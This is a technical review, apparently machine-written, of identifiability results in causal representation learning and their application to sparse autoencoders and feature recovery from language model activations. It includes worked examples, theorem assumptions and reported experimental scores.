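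Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved a version of this result for modern representation learning. If there are at least two independent latents, infinitely many invertible functions turn $Z$ into new variables with the same distribution, even though each new variable depends on every old one. For the uniform square, we can convert each coordinate to a normal variable, rotate the pair by 45 degrees and convert back. The new pair is also uniform on the square, but each new coordinate depends on both old ones.

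*A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) emphasises that the theorem holds even with infinite data. A method could still succeed on some datasets, because real data may have extra structure and the method may happen to be biased towards the right solution. Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models with six methods on seven image datasets to see how often this happens. The random seed and the training settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and the researchers found no reliable way to identify the good models without knowing the true latents.

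Latents that cause one another add a further ambiguity. In the earlier film-review example, genre and personal taste together determine a reviewer's opinion, so they describe the reviews as completely as genre and opinion do. Von Kügelgen, Besserve and colleagues (2023), in *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions*, call this kind of alternative a "spurious ICA solution". A preference for independent variables favors the spurious solution here, since taste is independent of genre but opinion isn't.

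### Identifiability and equivalence classes

The latents are identifiable up to an equivalence class if every solution that satisfies the assumptions and fits the data belongs to the same class as the true one. The smaller the class, the more researchers know about the latents. Joshi and colleagues match three classes to interpretability tasks.

| Equivalence class | What the estimates look like | Task it permits |
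|---|---|---|
| Affine | $\hat{Z} = AZ + c$ with $A$ invertible, so every estimate may mix all the latents | Classification with a linear boundary |
| Blockwise | Latents are mixed within a group but not between groups | Steering a concept that occupies a whole group |
| Elementwise | Each estimate depends on one latent, with unknown order and scale | Editing a single item |

An affine solution is enough for classification because a linear boundary stays linear. If $\hat{Z}_1 = Z_1 + Z_2$ and $\hat{Z}_2 = Z_1 - Z_2$, the rule $Z_1 > 0$ becomes $\hat{Z}_1 + \hat{Z}_2 > 0$. But changing $Z_1$ alone also requires knowing $A$. With a blockwise solution, a researcher could move the first ball without affecting the second, but might not know which combination of estimates moves it sideways.

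Joshi and colleagues rank elementwise identification as the strongest of the three and say it subsumes the others. That is true if "scale" means multiplying by a constant, but many theorems allow any smooth invertible rescaling of each latent. If $\hat{Z}_1 = Z_1^3$ and $\hat{Z}_2 = Z_2$, the straight boundary $Z_1 + Z_2 = 1$ becomes a curve, which a linear classifier cannot represent. The table is also more a proposal than a finding, because Joshi and colleagues list the weakest class that permits reliable steering or editing as an open question.

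Interventions can't narrow the answer beyond the elementwise class without further assumptions. Von Kügelgen and colleagues prove that for any intervention on the true latents, there is an intervention on the rescaled ones that changes the same number of variables and produces the same data. If a latent is a temperature, a method might return it in Celsius, in Fahrenheit or on a nonlinear scale, so researchers can't tell from the theorem what setting the estimate to 30 would do. They can still compare the strength of causal links, because a standard measure of how much one latent influences another is the same for all equivalent solutions.

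### What a constant latent reveals

Ahuja and colleagues proved their main result in two steps. They first showed that the recovered latents must be an affine transformation of the true ones, rather than any invertible transformation, and then used interventions to separate the latents.

The first step assumes that the mixing function $g$ and the learned decoder $h$ are polynomials of the same degree. With a single latent $z$ and quadratic functions, perfect reconstruction means $h(\hat{z}) = g(z)$ for every $z$. Under the theorem's conditions, this implies that both $\hat{z}$ and $\hat{z}^2$ are polynomials in $z$ of degree at most two. If $\hat{z}$ had degree two, $\hat{z}^2$ would have degree four, a contradiction. So $\hat{z}$ has degree one, which means $\hat{z} = az + m$.

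With two latents, each estimate is now a weighted sum plus a constant:

$$\hat{Z}_k = aZ_1 + bZ_2 + m.$$

Suppose someone fixes the first ball at position $c$ and takes many photographs while the second ball moves. The learning method must find an estimate that stays constant across these photographs. If the second ball is at $z_2$ in one photograph and at $z_2'$ in another, then

$$(ac + bz_2 + m) - (ac + bz_2' + m) = b(z_2 - z_2') = 0.$$

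Since $z_2$ and $z_2'$ differ, $b$ must be zero. The weight $a$ can't also be zero, because the estimate would then be constant and the map from latents to estimates wouldn't be invertible. So $\hat{Z}_k = aZ_1 + m$, which is the position of the first ball up to shift and scale. The rotated variable from earlier, $(Z_1 + Z_2)/\sqrt{2}$, fails the test because it changes whenever the second ball moves.

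The theorem for any number of latents makes the following assumptions:

1. The possible values of the latents fill some region of $n$-dimensional space, so no latent is an exact function of the others.
2. The mixing function is a polynomial of finite degree whose coefficient matrix has full column rank, which ensures that different latents give different data.
3. The learned decoder is a polynomial of the same degree and reconstructs the data perfectly, and the estimates also fill a region of $n$-dimensional space.
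4. In the data from the intervention, one latent $Z_i$ is constant and the possible values of the others fill a region of the remaining $n-1$ dimensions.
5. One of the estimates is constant on those data.

Under these conditions, the constant estimate equals $Z_i$ up to shift and scale. With one such intervention per latent, researchers can recover every latent up to order, shift and scale. They need to know which data come from the same intervention, but not which latent it fixed or at what value. The theorem requires no assumptions about how the latents are distributed or which ones cause which.

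The fourth assumption is essential. If the second ball were attached to the first, fixing one would fix both, and $b$ could be anything. However, the assumption doesn't require an intervention in the strict sense. Ahuja and colleagues note that it also covers ordinary photographs selected for having the same background colour, so for this theorem, observing a constant value works as well as setting it. Researchers can then identify which variable was constant, but not its effect on the others.

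In simulations with polynomial mixing, Ahuja and colleagues scored the estimates by their mean correlation coefficient (MCC), which matches each estimate to a true latent and averages the correlations. The score was between 60% and 80% after reconstruction alone and between 95% and 100% once they used the interventions. The theorem's conditions may be stricter than necessary. With ten latents and a cubic polynomial, the second assumption requires at least 286 numbers per observation, by my calculation from the paper's formula. The simulated data had 200, yet the scores were still 97% or higher.

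A polynomial is a poor model of most cameras. For general smooth mixing functions, Ahuja and colleagues prove only an approximate result, which requires many interventions on each latent at different values. They tested the approach on computer-generated pictures of two balls. With one intervention per latent, the MCC was between 33% and 43%, depending on how the balls' positions were related. With five, it rose to between 77% and 88%, and further interventions mostly made little difference.

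Their result is weaker for imperfect interventions, which leave a latent dependent on its causes. Suppose the first ball normally restricts where the second can go. An imperfect intervention might weaken this influence enough that the second ball can reach every part of the frame but still tends to stay near the first. The two positions are then still dependent, but the *range* of one no longer depends on the value of the other.

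Ahuja and colleagues show that such independent ranges are enough for blockwise identification. If the intervened latent has a range independent of $s$ of the other latents, one estimate mixes at most $n - s$ of the $n$ latents, and $s$ other estimates contain none of the latents in that mixture. With five latents and $s = 3$, for example, one estimate combines at most two latents. If $s = n - 1$, the estimate depends on a single latent, as it does when an intervention holds the latent constant.

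### Interventions that change a distribution

Many interventions only change how often a variable takes each of its values, without fixing it at one. Von Kügelgen and colleagues study perfect interventions of this type, in which the latent variable still varies but no longer depends on its causes. They allow any smooth invertible mixing function and any causal mechanisms, so they can't start from an affine solution as Ahuja and colleagues do.

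They compare how probable the same observation is in two datasets. Suppose the datasets differ only in the mechanism for $Z_1$, which has no causes among the latents. The probability density of an observation $x$ contains one factor for each mechanism and another for the mixing function. When we divide one density by the other, everything the datasets share cancels:

$$\frac{\tilde{p}(x)}{p(x)} = \frac{\tilde{p}_1(z_1)}{p_1(z_1)}.$$

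The left side depends only on the data, and the right side only on $z_1$. If the intervention moves the mean of $Z_1$ from 0 to 1 and the variance stays at 1, the ratio is $e^{z_1 - 1/2}$. Its logarithm is $z_1 - \tfrac{1}{2}$, so we can recover $Z_1$ directly from the data, no matter how complicated the mixing function is. In general, the theorem requires the ratio to always rise or always fall as $z_1$ increases, because otherwise different values of $Z_1$ could give the same ratio.

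For a latent $Z_2$ that depends on $Z_1$, the same comparison gives $\tilde{p}_2(z_2)/p_2(z_2 \mid z_1)$, which involves both latents. If we instead compare two different perfect interventions on $Z_2$, neither new mechanism depends on $Z_1$, so the ratio is again a function of $z_2$ alone. The theorem for more than two latents therefore requires a pair of perfect interventions on each latent. Researchers need to know which datasets form a pair, but not which latent the pair changes.

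When there are only two latents, ordinary data and one perfect intervention on each latent are enough to recover them. The difficult part of the proof is ruling out solutions that attribute each intervention to the wrong latent. von Kügelgen and colleagues show that such a solution can fit only if the original and altered mechanisms match in a very particular way, and they assume this doesn't happen. They checked the theorem on 50 simulated two-latent systems. In most cases the model with the correct causal graph and intervention targets fitted new data best, and it was the only one that came close to recovering the latents.

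Imperfect interventions can't give such a strong result in general. Suppose a different group of reviewers has different tastes, but opinion depends on genre and taste exactly as before. A description in terms of genre and taste and one in terms of genre and opinion account for this change equally well, so the new data don't help us choose between them.

### Score functions and several changes at once

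Varici, Acartürk and colleagues build algorithms from closely related comparisons. They use the score function, which is the gradient of the log of the probability density. The difference between the scores of two datasets is the gradient of the log of the ratio above. In the example with a shifted mean, that log is $z_1 - \tfrac{1}{2}$, so the difference is (1, 0) and only the first coordinate of the score changes. In the coordinates rotated by 45 degrees, the same difference is (0.71, −0.71), so both coordinates change. An algorithm can therefore search for the encoder that minimizes the number of score coordinates that change across the datasets.

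*Score-based Causal Representation Learning with Interventions* (Varici, Acartürk and colleagues, 2023) introduced this idea for linear mixing, and *Score-based Causal Representation Learning* (Varici, Acartürk and colleagues, 2024) extended it to general mixing functions. The extension requires two perfect (or "hard") interventions per latent, as in von Kügelgen and colleagues' work, but researchers don't have to know which datasets form a pair.

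With imperfect ("soft") interventions and linear mixing, each latent's estimate may also include that latent's direct and indirect causes. For instance, an estimate of a reviewer's opinion might be a weighted sum of opinion and genre. For linear causal models, no method can do better with soft interventions.

All these results assume that each intervention changes only one latent, which is often unrealistic. In genetics, for example, an experiment aimed at one gene may affect others. *Linear Causal Representation Learning from Unknown Multi-node Interventions* (Varici, Acartürk and colleagues, 2024) allows each intervention to change several unknown latents, provided the combinations are varied enough. Suppose there are three latents and three interventions, which change latents 1 and 2, latents 1 and 3, and latents 2 and 3. Adding the score differences for the first two interventions and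 subtracting the score difference for the third leaves twice the effect of changing latent 1 alone. If latents 1 and 2 always changed together, no combination of the score differences could separate their effects.

The algorithm has to find such combinations without knowing the targets, and in the worst case the search grows exponentially with the number of latents. In simulations with four to eight latents and linear causal models, the MCC was between 0.87 and 0.98. The algorithm recovered the causal graphs less accurately than the latents. With eight latents and perfect interventions, the estimated graph had nine to ten errors on average, while the true graph had about 14 edges.

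| Source | Mixing function | Interventions | Latents recovered up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahuja and colleagues | Polynomial | One per latent, holding it constant | Order, shift and scale |
| Ahuja and colleagues | Polynomial | Imperfect, with independent ranges | Mixing within blocks |
| von Kügelgen and colleagues, two latents | Any smooth invertible | One perfect per latent, plus ordinary data | Order and smooth rescaling |
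| von Kügelgen and colleagues, any number | Any smooth invertible | Two perfect per latent, pairs known | Order and smooth rescaling |
| Varici and colleagues | Any smooth invertible | Two perfect per latent, pairs unknown, plus ordinary data | Order and smooth rescaling |
| Varici and colleagues | Linear | One per latent | Order and scale if perfect, mixing with causes if soft |
| Varici and colleagues, several targets | Linear | As many independent combinations as latents | Order and scale if perfect, mixing with causes if soft |

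Stronger assumptions about the mixing function generally reduce the number of interventions required. But every result in the table that recovers all the latents separately needs interventions that reach each of them. Varici and colleagues cite a proof that, under linear mixing, full recovery is impossible if some latent with at least one cause is not changed in any dataset. This requirement is hard to meet with data such as film reviews, where nobody has a complete list of the latents.

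### Pairs, time and sparsity

Other methods use pairs of observations that share some of their latents, such as photographs of the same scene before and after one of two balls moves. Any estimate that is the same in both photographs can't depend on the ball that moved, at least once the solution is affine. A pair is more informative than two separate datasets because it shows how a change affects a single case. It is also harder to obtain, as von Kügelgen and colleagues point out, unless the researchers control the scene.

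Another option is to use the order of observations in time. Consider again the two independent normal variables that no one could tell from their rotation. Suppose that $Z_1$ changes slowly, with a correlation of 0.9 between one moment and the next, and $Z_2$ changes quickly, with a correlation of 0.1. The rotated variables are still independent at any one moment, but the correlation between $\hat{Z}_1$ now and $\hat{Z}_2$ a moment later is

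$$\frac{0.1 - 0.9}{2} = -0.4.$$

This correlation is zero for the true latents, so a method that looks for variables that are unrelated both at each moment and across time will reject the rotation. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Morioka (2023) review extensions of ICA that use time structure or additional information, such as a class label, to make non-linear mixing identifiable. Many of these methods assume that the latents don't influence one another within a single time step, although newer ones relax this assumption.

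Sparsity is a third source of information. Some researchers assume that each latent has only a few direct causes, or that only a few latents change from one moment to the next. A remix of the latents usually makes more variables depend on one another or change together, so the sparsest solution is more likely to be the true one. The algorithms of Varici and colleagues rely on a similar preference, but the interventions justify it. When sparsity is just an assumption about the world, the result is only as reliable as that assumption.

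Ahuja and colleagues also show that data collected without interventions determine the latents up to order, shift and scale if the mixing is polynomial and each latent has a bounded range that doesn't depend on the others. This generalises the example of the square and the diamond, because the latents may be dependent as long as their possible values fill a box. In simulations, the MCC was 91% to 99% for independent uniform latents, but 59% to 73% for latents linked by a causal model, where the theorem doesn't apply.

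### A trial with coloured light

Identifiability theorems usually assume unlimited data and a learning method that finds the best solution. Most researchers have tested their methods on synthetic data that satisfy the methods' assumptions. In *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System* (2025), Gamella, Bing and Runge tried three methods on a physical device whose hidden causes they controlled.

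The device is a tunnel with a lamp at one end, a camera at the other and two rotating polarising filters between them. The five latents are the brightness of the lamp's red, green and blue lights and the angles of the two filters. The filters dim the light by an amount that depends on the angle between them, and reflections at the edge of the picture show the angle of each filter. The mixing of latents into pictures is simple by the standards of the field. A small neural network can imitate the pictures convincingly, and another network, trained on the true latent values, can recover all five latents from the pictures.

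The researchers ran each method on the real measurements and again on simulated measurements without noise.

- A contrastive method used 60,000 pictures from ordinary conditions and from interventions on each latent. Its MCC was 0.89 on simulated pictures but only 0.29 on real ones, and it produced very different causal graphs each time it ran.
- A multiview method compared the pictures with readings from other sensors to find the latents they share. It recovered the colours of the lamp but not the filter angles, even though the angle sensors measured them almost perfectly.
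- A method for time series, CITRIS, knew which latent had changed at each step. It failed on both kinds of data, with average $R^2$ scores of 0.09 and 0.12 for matching each latent to its estimate, where 1 would be perfect.

The contrastive method assumes that the same latents always give the same picture. In the real tunnel, the lamp flickers and the camera adds noise, and the amount of noise depends on the filters. These variations were the main difference between the two sets of pictures, so they probably explain the drop in performance. The other two methods did about equally badly with and without noise, so their failures must have other causes as well. The multiview method's training objective didn't lead its network to extract the filter angles, even though the pictures contain that information and the network can learn to extract it.

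Gamella and colleagues took reasonable care to be fair. They reproduced the methods' original experiments, searched over many training settings and consulted the developers of the first two methods. But they tested only one method from each family, chosen partly because its code was available, and they omitted CITRIS's step for choosing the best model because that step requires the true latents. They also generated the lamp and filter settings from artificial causal models, so the trial provides little evidence about whether the assumptions about causal structure hold in nature. As they point out, failure in such a simple system is a bad sign for harder ones, but success would not guarantee that the methods work elsewhere.

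Simulations are better suited to testing assumptions about causal structure, because researchers can change that structure. *CausalVerse* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2025) provides realistic simulated scenes with known causes, and users can adjust the causal graph, the interventions and the dependence on time to match what a method requires. Researchers can use such a benchmark to find out which assumption a method depends on, but simulated images may lack the kind of noise that made the contrastive method fail in the tunnel. Gamella and colleagues argue that the theory is quite advanced and that a lack of robust, reproducible implementations is now also holding the field back.

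## Recovering variables from the activations of language models

Gamella and colleagues could check their estimates because they had set the lamp and the filters themselves. Researchers who apply identifiability theory to a language model cannot check theirs this way. Training shaped the model's activations to predict text rather than to represent a particular list of variables, so nobody knows the true latent variables behind them, or even whether there are any.

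Researchers therefore have to decide what a method is supposed to recover. In *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2025) make the usual assumption that hidden concepts produce a text, and also assume that the model encodes these concepts in its activations. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) point out that nobody can check such a result without access to the true concepts. They ask only whether two training runs of the same method produce the same features.

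Repeatability is a weaker requirement, because two runs that agree may both have found something like the sum of an oven's settings. If they disagree, at least one has failed to find the network's own variables. Features that look sensible aren't much of a safeguard either. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) notes that SAEs, probes and even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which a standard analysis of brain scans found regions in a dead salmon that seemed to respond to human emotions.

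Most of the proposals below assume that activations are a linear mixture of features, which makes the theory easier than it is for photographs. But a model may encode far more concepts than its activations have dimensions, in which case a linear map must give the same activation to some different combinations of concepts. The theorems in the previous section assume that this does not happen.

### Why sparsity does not fix the features

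Suppose an SAE has learned four feature directions for activations with two entries:

$$d_1 = (1, 0), \quad d_2 = (0, 1), \quad d_3 = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}}(1, 1), \quad d_4 = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}}(1, -1).$$

The activation (3, 1) then has several exact descriptions with two active features:

$$3d_1 + d_2 \;=\; 2d_1 + \sqrt{2}\,d_3 \;=\; 2\sqrt{2}\,d_3 + \sqrt{2}\,d_4.$$

Setting the strength of $d_1$ to zero changes the activation to (0, 1) under the first description and to (1, 1) under the second, but leaves it at (3, 1) under the third. The effect of switching this feature off therefore depends on which description is used, even though the directions are fixed.

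The usual penalty on the sum of the strengths does favour the second description, because its sum is 3.41 and the sums for the first and third are 4 and 4.24. But a lower sum has nothing to do with how the network uses the activation. The penalty can also make an SAE learn the wrong directions. If two perpendicular features always occur together with strength 1, an SAE can reduce the penalty from 2 to 1.41 by learning a single merged direction. Many current SAEs instead use TopK, which keeps the $k$ strongest features and sets the others to zero. With $k = 2$, TopK does not favour any of the three descriptions.

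Nelson and colleagues prove that this ambiguity can arise no matter how good the encoder is. For some dictionaries (sets of feature directions), any continuous encoder has an alternative that reconstructs the activations equally well but activates different features on some inputs. Two SAEs can therefore have the same feature directions and still differ in which features they mark as present in a text.

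The ambiguity disappears if the directions are close enough to orthogonal. The classical condition, from the theory of compressed sensing, is the restricted isometry property. Let $D$ be the matrix whose columns are the directions, and let $z$ be a vector of strengths with few non-zero entries. The condition is that, for some $\delta$ below 1,

$$(1-\delta)\lVert z\rVert^2 \le \lVert Dz\rVert^2 \le (1+\delta)\lVert z\rVert^2.$$

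Suppose two descriptions $z$ and $z'$, each with $k$ active features, give the same activation. Then $D(z - z') = 0$, and $z - z'$ has at most $2k$ non-zero entries. If the condition holds for all such sparse vectors, the left-hand inequality gives $z - z' = 0$, so the two descriptions are the same. The four directions above fail the condition because the first two descriptions differ by $(1, 1, -\sqrt{2}, 0)$, which has length 2, but $D$ maps it to zero.

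Nobody can check the condition for every combination of features in a large dictionary, so Nelson and colleagues require it only for combinations that come from pairs of actual inputs. Their theorem also assumes that any two features sometimes occur apart, that two inputs sometimes share exactly one feature, and that the strengths vary enough. Shared features help identify individual directions. For example, if each input has two active features, inputs that use features 1 and 2 lie in one plane, and inputs that use features 1 and 3 lie in another. The planes meet in a line, which is the direction of feature 1. Under these assumptions, two SAEs have nearly the same directions and strengths, apart from order and sign, and the difference vanishes as the reconstruction error goes to zero.

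They tested three changes to a TopK SAE. AbsTopK allows negative strengths, so that a direction and its opposite don't need separate features. The identifiable SAE (iSAE) adds a penalty that pushes features towards orthogonality if they are likely to interact. The last version also computes the strengths in five steps instead of one, because a single step often doesn't find the best description. The table shows the overlap between the features active in two runs, measured as the number active in both divided by the number active in either.

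| Version | Agreement, synthetic data | Agreement, Pythia-160M | Reconstruction error, Pythia-160M |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.11 | 0.40 | 0.166 |
| AbsTopK | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.177 |
| iSAE | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.179 |
| iSAE, five steps | 1.00 | 0.38 | 0.148 |

On synthetic data with 4,096 known features, the full method was almost perfectly repeatable. On the activations of Pythia, a small language model, it was slightly less repeatable than plain TopK, although its reconstructions were the best. Allowing negative strengths was the most effective change. Nelson and colleagues attribute the lower repeatability to the difficulty of training the five-step encoder. The theorem may also have little bearing on errors this large, since they had scaled the activations to length one and an error of 0.148 is far from zero. Their experiments support the theory when the data are sparse mixtures of features,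 but don't establish whether Pythia's activations are such mixtures.

### Training on differences between texts

Joshi and colleagues deal with the excess of concepts by modelling only what differs between two texts. One of their pairs is "pretty pink round matte frame" and "ugly grey round metallic frame". The description, colour and texture change, but the shape and the object don't. If the activation is $z = Ac$ for a vector of concepts $c$, subtraction removes everything that stays the same:

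$$\delta^z = \tilde{z} - z = A(\tilde{c} - c) = A_V\,\delta^c_V,$$

where $V$ is the set of concepts that change in at least some pairs. The activations now need at least as many dimensions as there are *changing* concepts, which is much easier to satisfy.

Their sparse shift autoencoder (SSAE) has a linear encoder $r$ and a linear decoder $q$, apart from constant terms, and solves

$$\min_{r,q}\ \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \delta^z - q(r(\delta^z))\rVert_2^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\,\lVert r(\delta^z)\rVert_0 \le \beta.$$

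$\lVert\cdot\rVert_0$ counts non-zero entries, so the constraint limits the average number of concepts that change in a pair. In practice the researchers limit the sum of the entries' absolute values instead. An SSAE relies on few concepts changing between two texts, rather than on few features being active in a text, as an ordinary SAE does.

The guarantee depends on five assumptions:

1. The activations are linear in the concepts.
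2. Different changes in the concepts in $V$ produce different changes in the activations.
3. The observed changes span the whole space of these concepts.
4. For each concept in $V$, every other concept in $V$ changes in at least some pairs that leave the first one fixed.
5. The sizes of the changes vary continuously.

If $\beta$ equals the true average number of changes and training finds the best solution, the SSAE recovers the changes up to order and scale, and each column of the decoder is a steering vector for one concept. The true average is unknown for real texts. The proof follows the same two steps as that of Ahuja and colleagues. First, perfect reconstruction restricts the solution to a linear mixture of the true changes. Second, any mixture that does more than reorder and rescale them increases the average number of non-zero entries.

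### Sentiment and topic that always change together

The fourth assumption is the easiest to violate by accident. Suppose each pair contrasts a favourable review of a comedy with a hostile review of a horror film. Sentiment changes by $s$ along direction $v_S$ and topic changes by $t$ along direction $v_T$, so the activations differ by $s\,v_S + t\,v_T$.

If the two changes are always in the same proportion, say $t = s$, every difference is a multiple of $v_S + v_T$. The separate directions never appear in the data, and any method can recover only their sum. If the sizes vary independently but neither is ever zero, the differences fill a plane. Sparsity still can't locate the two directions within it, because

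$$s\,v_S + t\,v_T = \frac{s+t}{2}(v_S + v_T) + \frac{s-t}{2}(v_S - v_T).$$

Both sides have two non-zero strengths in practically every pair, so the true directions and the remix satisfy the constraint equally well.

Now add some pairs in which only sentiment changes. The true description of these pairs needs one non-zero strength and the remix needs two, so the remix loses. But this fixes only the sentiment direction. Since

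$$s\,v_S + t\,v_T = (s-t)\,v_S + t\,(v_S + v_T),$$

the solution that uses $v_S + v_T$ as its "topic" direction is still as sparse as the truth, and steering along that direction would change sentiment as well. Pairs in which topic changes alone are needed to exclude it. More reviews of the original kind would not help, whatever the training objective. A researcher could also steer along many directions in the plane and judge the sentiment and topic of the resulting texts separately, but then those judgements supply the missing information.

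The assumption allows concepts to be correlated and several to change at once. With three concepts, it is enough to have pairs that change the first and second, the first and third, and the second and third.

Joshi and colleagues compared SSAEs with ordinary SAEs and with linear probes trained on labels, using the final-layer activations of Gemma-2-2B. They scored each method by its mean correlation coefficient (MCC) with the labelled concepts.

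| Dataset | SSAE | Best ordinary SAE | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language of a word | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Two correlated concepts | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| Truthfulness | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Sycophancy | 0.71 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Refusal | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.90 |
| Gender and profession in biographies | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.97 |

The SSAE's large advantage is on the two correlated concepts, where each pair changes only one concept and so satisfies the fourth assumption by design. On the four datasets of real text, the SSAE did only slightly better than the best ordinary SAE, and probes with labels did better than both. The SSAE's English-to-French steering vector, learned from words for occupations, also worked on words for household objects, where vectors from ordinary SAEs did no better than simple baselines.

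Higher correlation scores generally went with more accurate steering vectors. However, when the SSAE had more features than there were changing concepts, steering became more accurate but the correlation score dropped substantially. Good steering may therefore not require recovering every concept separately.

Goyal and colleagues (2025) start from a model's behaviour and look for the "causal differentiating concepts" that mediate it. They use contrastive learning, in which a network learns by comparing examples. According to Joshi and colleagues, Goyal's approach is identifiable but can't extract steering vectors. That would make it more useful for explaining what a behaviour depends on than for changing it.

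### Links between features

In an ordinary SAE, each token's features are independent of those at other tokens. Song, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Interpretability with Identifiable Temporal-Instantaneous Representation*, use the dependence between features as a source of information, much as other methods use the order of observations in time. For feature $i$ at token $t$ they assume

$$z_{t,i} = \sum_{\tau,j} B_{i,j,\tau}\,z_{t-\tau,j} + \sum_j M_{i,j}\,z_{t,j} + \varepsilon_{t,i}.$$

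The coefficients $B$ describe the influence of earlier tokens, such as a "not" that later affects sentiment. The coefficients $M$ describe relations within one token, for example between two features that exclude each other, and $\varepsilon$ is independent noise. The activations are a linear function of the features. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{reconstruction}} + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\hat{\varepsilon}_t\rVert_1 + \beta\Big(\sum_\tau \lVert\hat{B}_\tau\rVert_1 + \lVert\hat{M}\rVert_1\Big).$$

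The last term makes the links sparse, not the features. The noise term corresponds to a Laplace distribution because normally distributed noise would look the same after a rotation.

The features are then identifiable up to order and scale if their joint distribution is smooth and positive, if earlier features alter it in enough different ways, and if the links are sparse enough that no feature has a neighbour linked to all of that feature's other neighbours. To guarantee that the links can be recovered too, the theorem also requires any two linked features at the same token to differ in at least one cause at earlier tokens.

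Song and colleagues report that earlier methods for causal representation learning handle dozens or hundreds of latents, whereas analysing language models requires thousands. Their linear version is fast enough for synthetic data on that scale, and they found meaningful relationships between concepts in the activations of real models. But the method assumes an invertible linear map, so it can't have more features than the activations have dimensions. SAEs can, which was one of their main attractions. A non-zero $B$ shows that an earlier feature helps to predict a later one, but patching is needed to test whether the network actually transmits it.

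### Near-orthogonal features and isolated interventions

Even when researchers have chosen a set of features, changing one may change the others. Suppose the later layers compute the value of feature $k$ from an activation $x$ as $f_k^\top x$, where the unit vector $f_k$ is the feature's direction. Adding $\delta f_j$ to the activation then changes the value of feature $k$ by $\delta f_k^\top f_j$. If the cosine of the angle between the two directions is 0.3, increasing feature $j$ by 10 also increases feature $k$ by 3.

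Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, reduce this interference with a penalty on overlapping directions:

$$\ell(x) = \frac{\lVert\hat{x} - x\rVert_2}{\lVert x\rVert_2} + \lambda \sum_{j<k} (f_j^\top f_k)^2.$$

Under a linear model of this kind, they prove a bound on the difference between the output that an isolated intervention should produce and the actual output. The part of the bound due to the intervention is proportional to $\delta^2(d-1)\mu$, where $d$ is the number of features and $\mu$ is the average squared cosine between them. The bound limits the side effects of changing whichever features one has but, unlike the theorems above, does not guarantee that they are the right features.

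With $d$ features in $m$ dimensions, $\mu$ cannot be arbitrarily small, because $(d-1)\mu$ is at least $d/m - 1$. Miller and colleagues used 65,536 features for Gemma 2 2B, whose activations have 2,304 dimensions, so $(d-1)\mu$ is at least 27. Even with the best possible directions, the combined side effects could be about five times as large as the intended change ($\sqrt{27} \approx 5.2$), though they would be spread thinly over all the other features. The bound is therefore too loose to guarantee much at this scale, and the case for the penalty depends on experiments.

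They trained the SAE with the penalty, inserted it in the middle of the model, and fine-tuned the model around it on math problems. They then replaced the feature for one male first name with the feature for another while the model solved word problems. Across 3,960 examples, the new name appeared in 74.9% of solutions with the strongest penalty and 62.2% without it, and arithmetic accuracy was about the same. Other measures of interference improved only slightly. The share of the original wording that stayed in the solution, in the same order, rose from 76.3% to 77.3% with the strongest penalty, but weaker penalties lowered it.

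These results are good evidence that the penalty makes names easier to swap. They are weaker evidence about isolation in general, because the name in a word problem doesn't affect the answer, as Miller and colleagues acknowledge. Another of their examples shows how hard it is to predict an effect from a feature's description. They replaced "Mike" with a feature that responds to passages about fish tanks, and the model solved the problem correctly with a main character called Aquaman. The substitution makes sense in hindsight, but few people would have predicted it. The features also belong to a fine-tuned model, so the method builds variables into a network more than it discovers them.

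### A quantity that no rotation can change

Dhor and Chen (2026), in *Intrinsic Structure*, argue that SAE features vary between runs because the training objective describes one layer's activations in isolation and ignores what the network does with them. They treat the passage through the layers as a process in time. Let $\Psi(x)$ be a list of functions of the activation $x$ at one token, and let $u$ be the input that the layer receives from other tokens through attention. If the functions are chosen well, their values at the next layer are linear in their present values:

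$$\Psi(x_{\text{next}}) = A\,\Psi(x) + Bu.$$

Changing to new coordinates with an invertible matrix $R$ replaces $A$ with $RAR^{-1}$, which has the same eigenvalues. Suppose one function shrinks to 0.9 of its value at each layer and another to 0.1. If we rotate the pair by 45 degrees, the matrix changes as follows:

$$\begin{pmatrix}0.9 & 0\\ 0 & 0.1\end{pmatrix} \;\longrightarrow\; \begin{pmatrix}0.5 & -0.4\\ -0.4 & 0.5\end{pmatrix}.$$

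Every entry is different, but the eigenvalues are still 0.9 and 0.1. Dhor and Chen prove that researchers can estimate the eigenvalues, up to their order, from $M$ samples with an error that shrinks like $1/\sqrt{M}$. The proof requires a list of functions that is closed under the network's layers, meaning that each function's value at the next layer is again a combination of functions on the list. This is a strong condition, and the ordinary SAE objective does not encourage it.

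The estimates converged in all three language models tested, and at the predicted rate in one of them, Qwen3-8B-Base. But the associated directions were not especially useful for explaining behaviour. On the task of naming the indirect object, they predicted the effects of ablation better than random directions but worse than principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. A test based on the eigenvalues also classified two copies of one architecture, trained from different seeds, as different models. Dhor and Chen conclude that "the identifiable object and the legible object are not the same object". The eigenvalues may identify a network, but by themselves they don't provide a variable, such as sentiment, that a researcher could set.

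### Neurons as units

All these methods look for new directions because researchers had largely given up on individual neurons. In its work on SAEs, Anthropic (2023) wrote that the neuron is not "a natural unit for human understanding", because many neurons are polysemantic. Several studies in 2026 have reopened the question of whether neurons are natural units.

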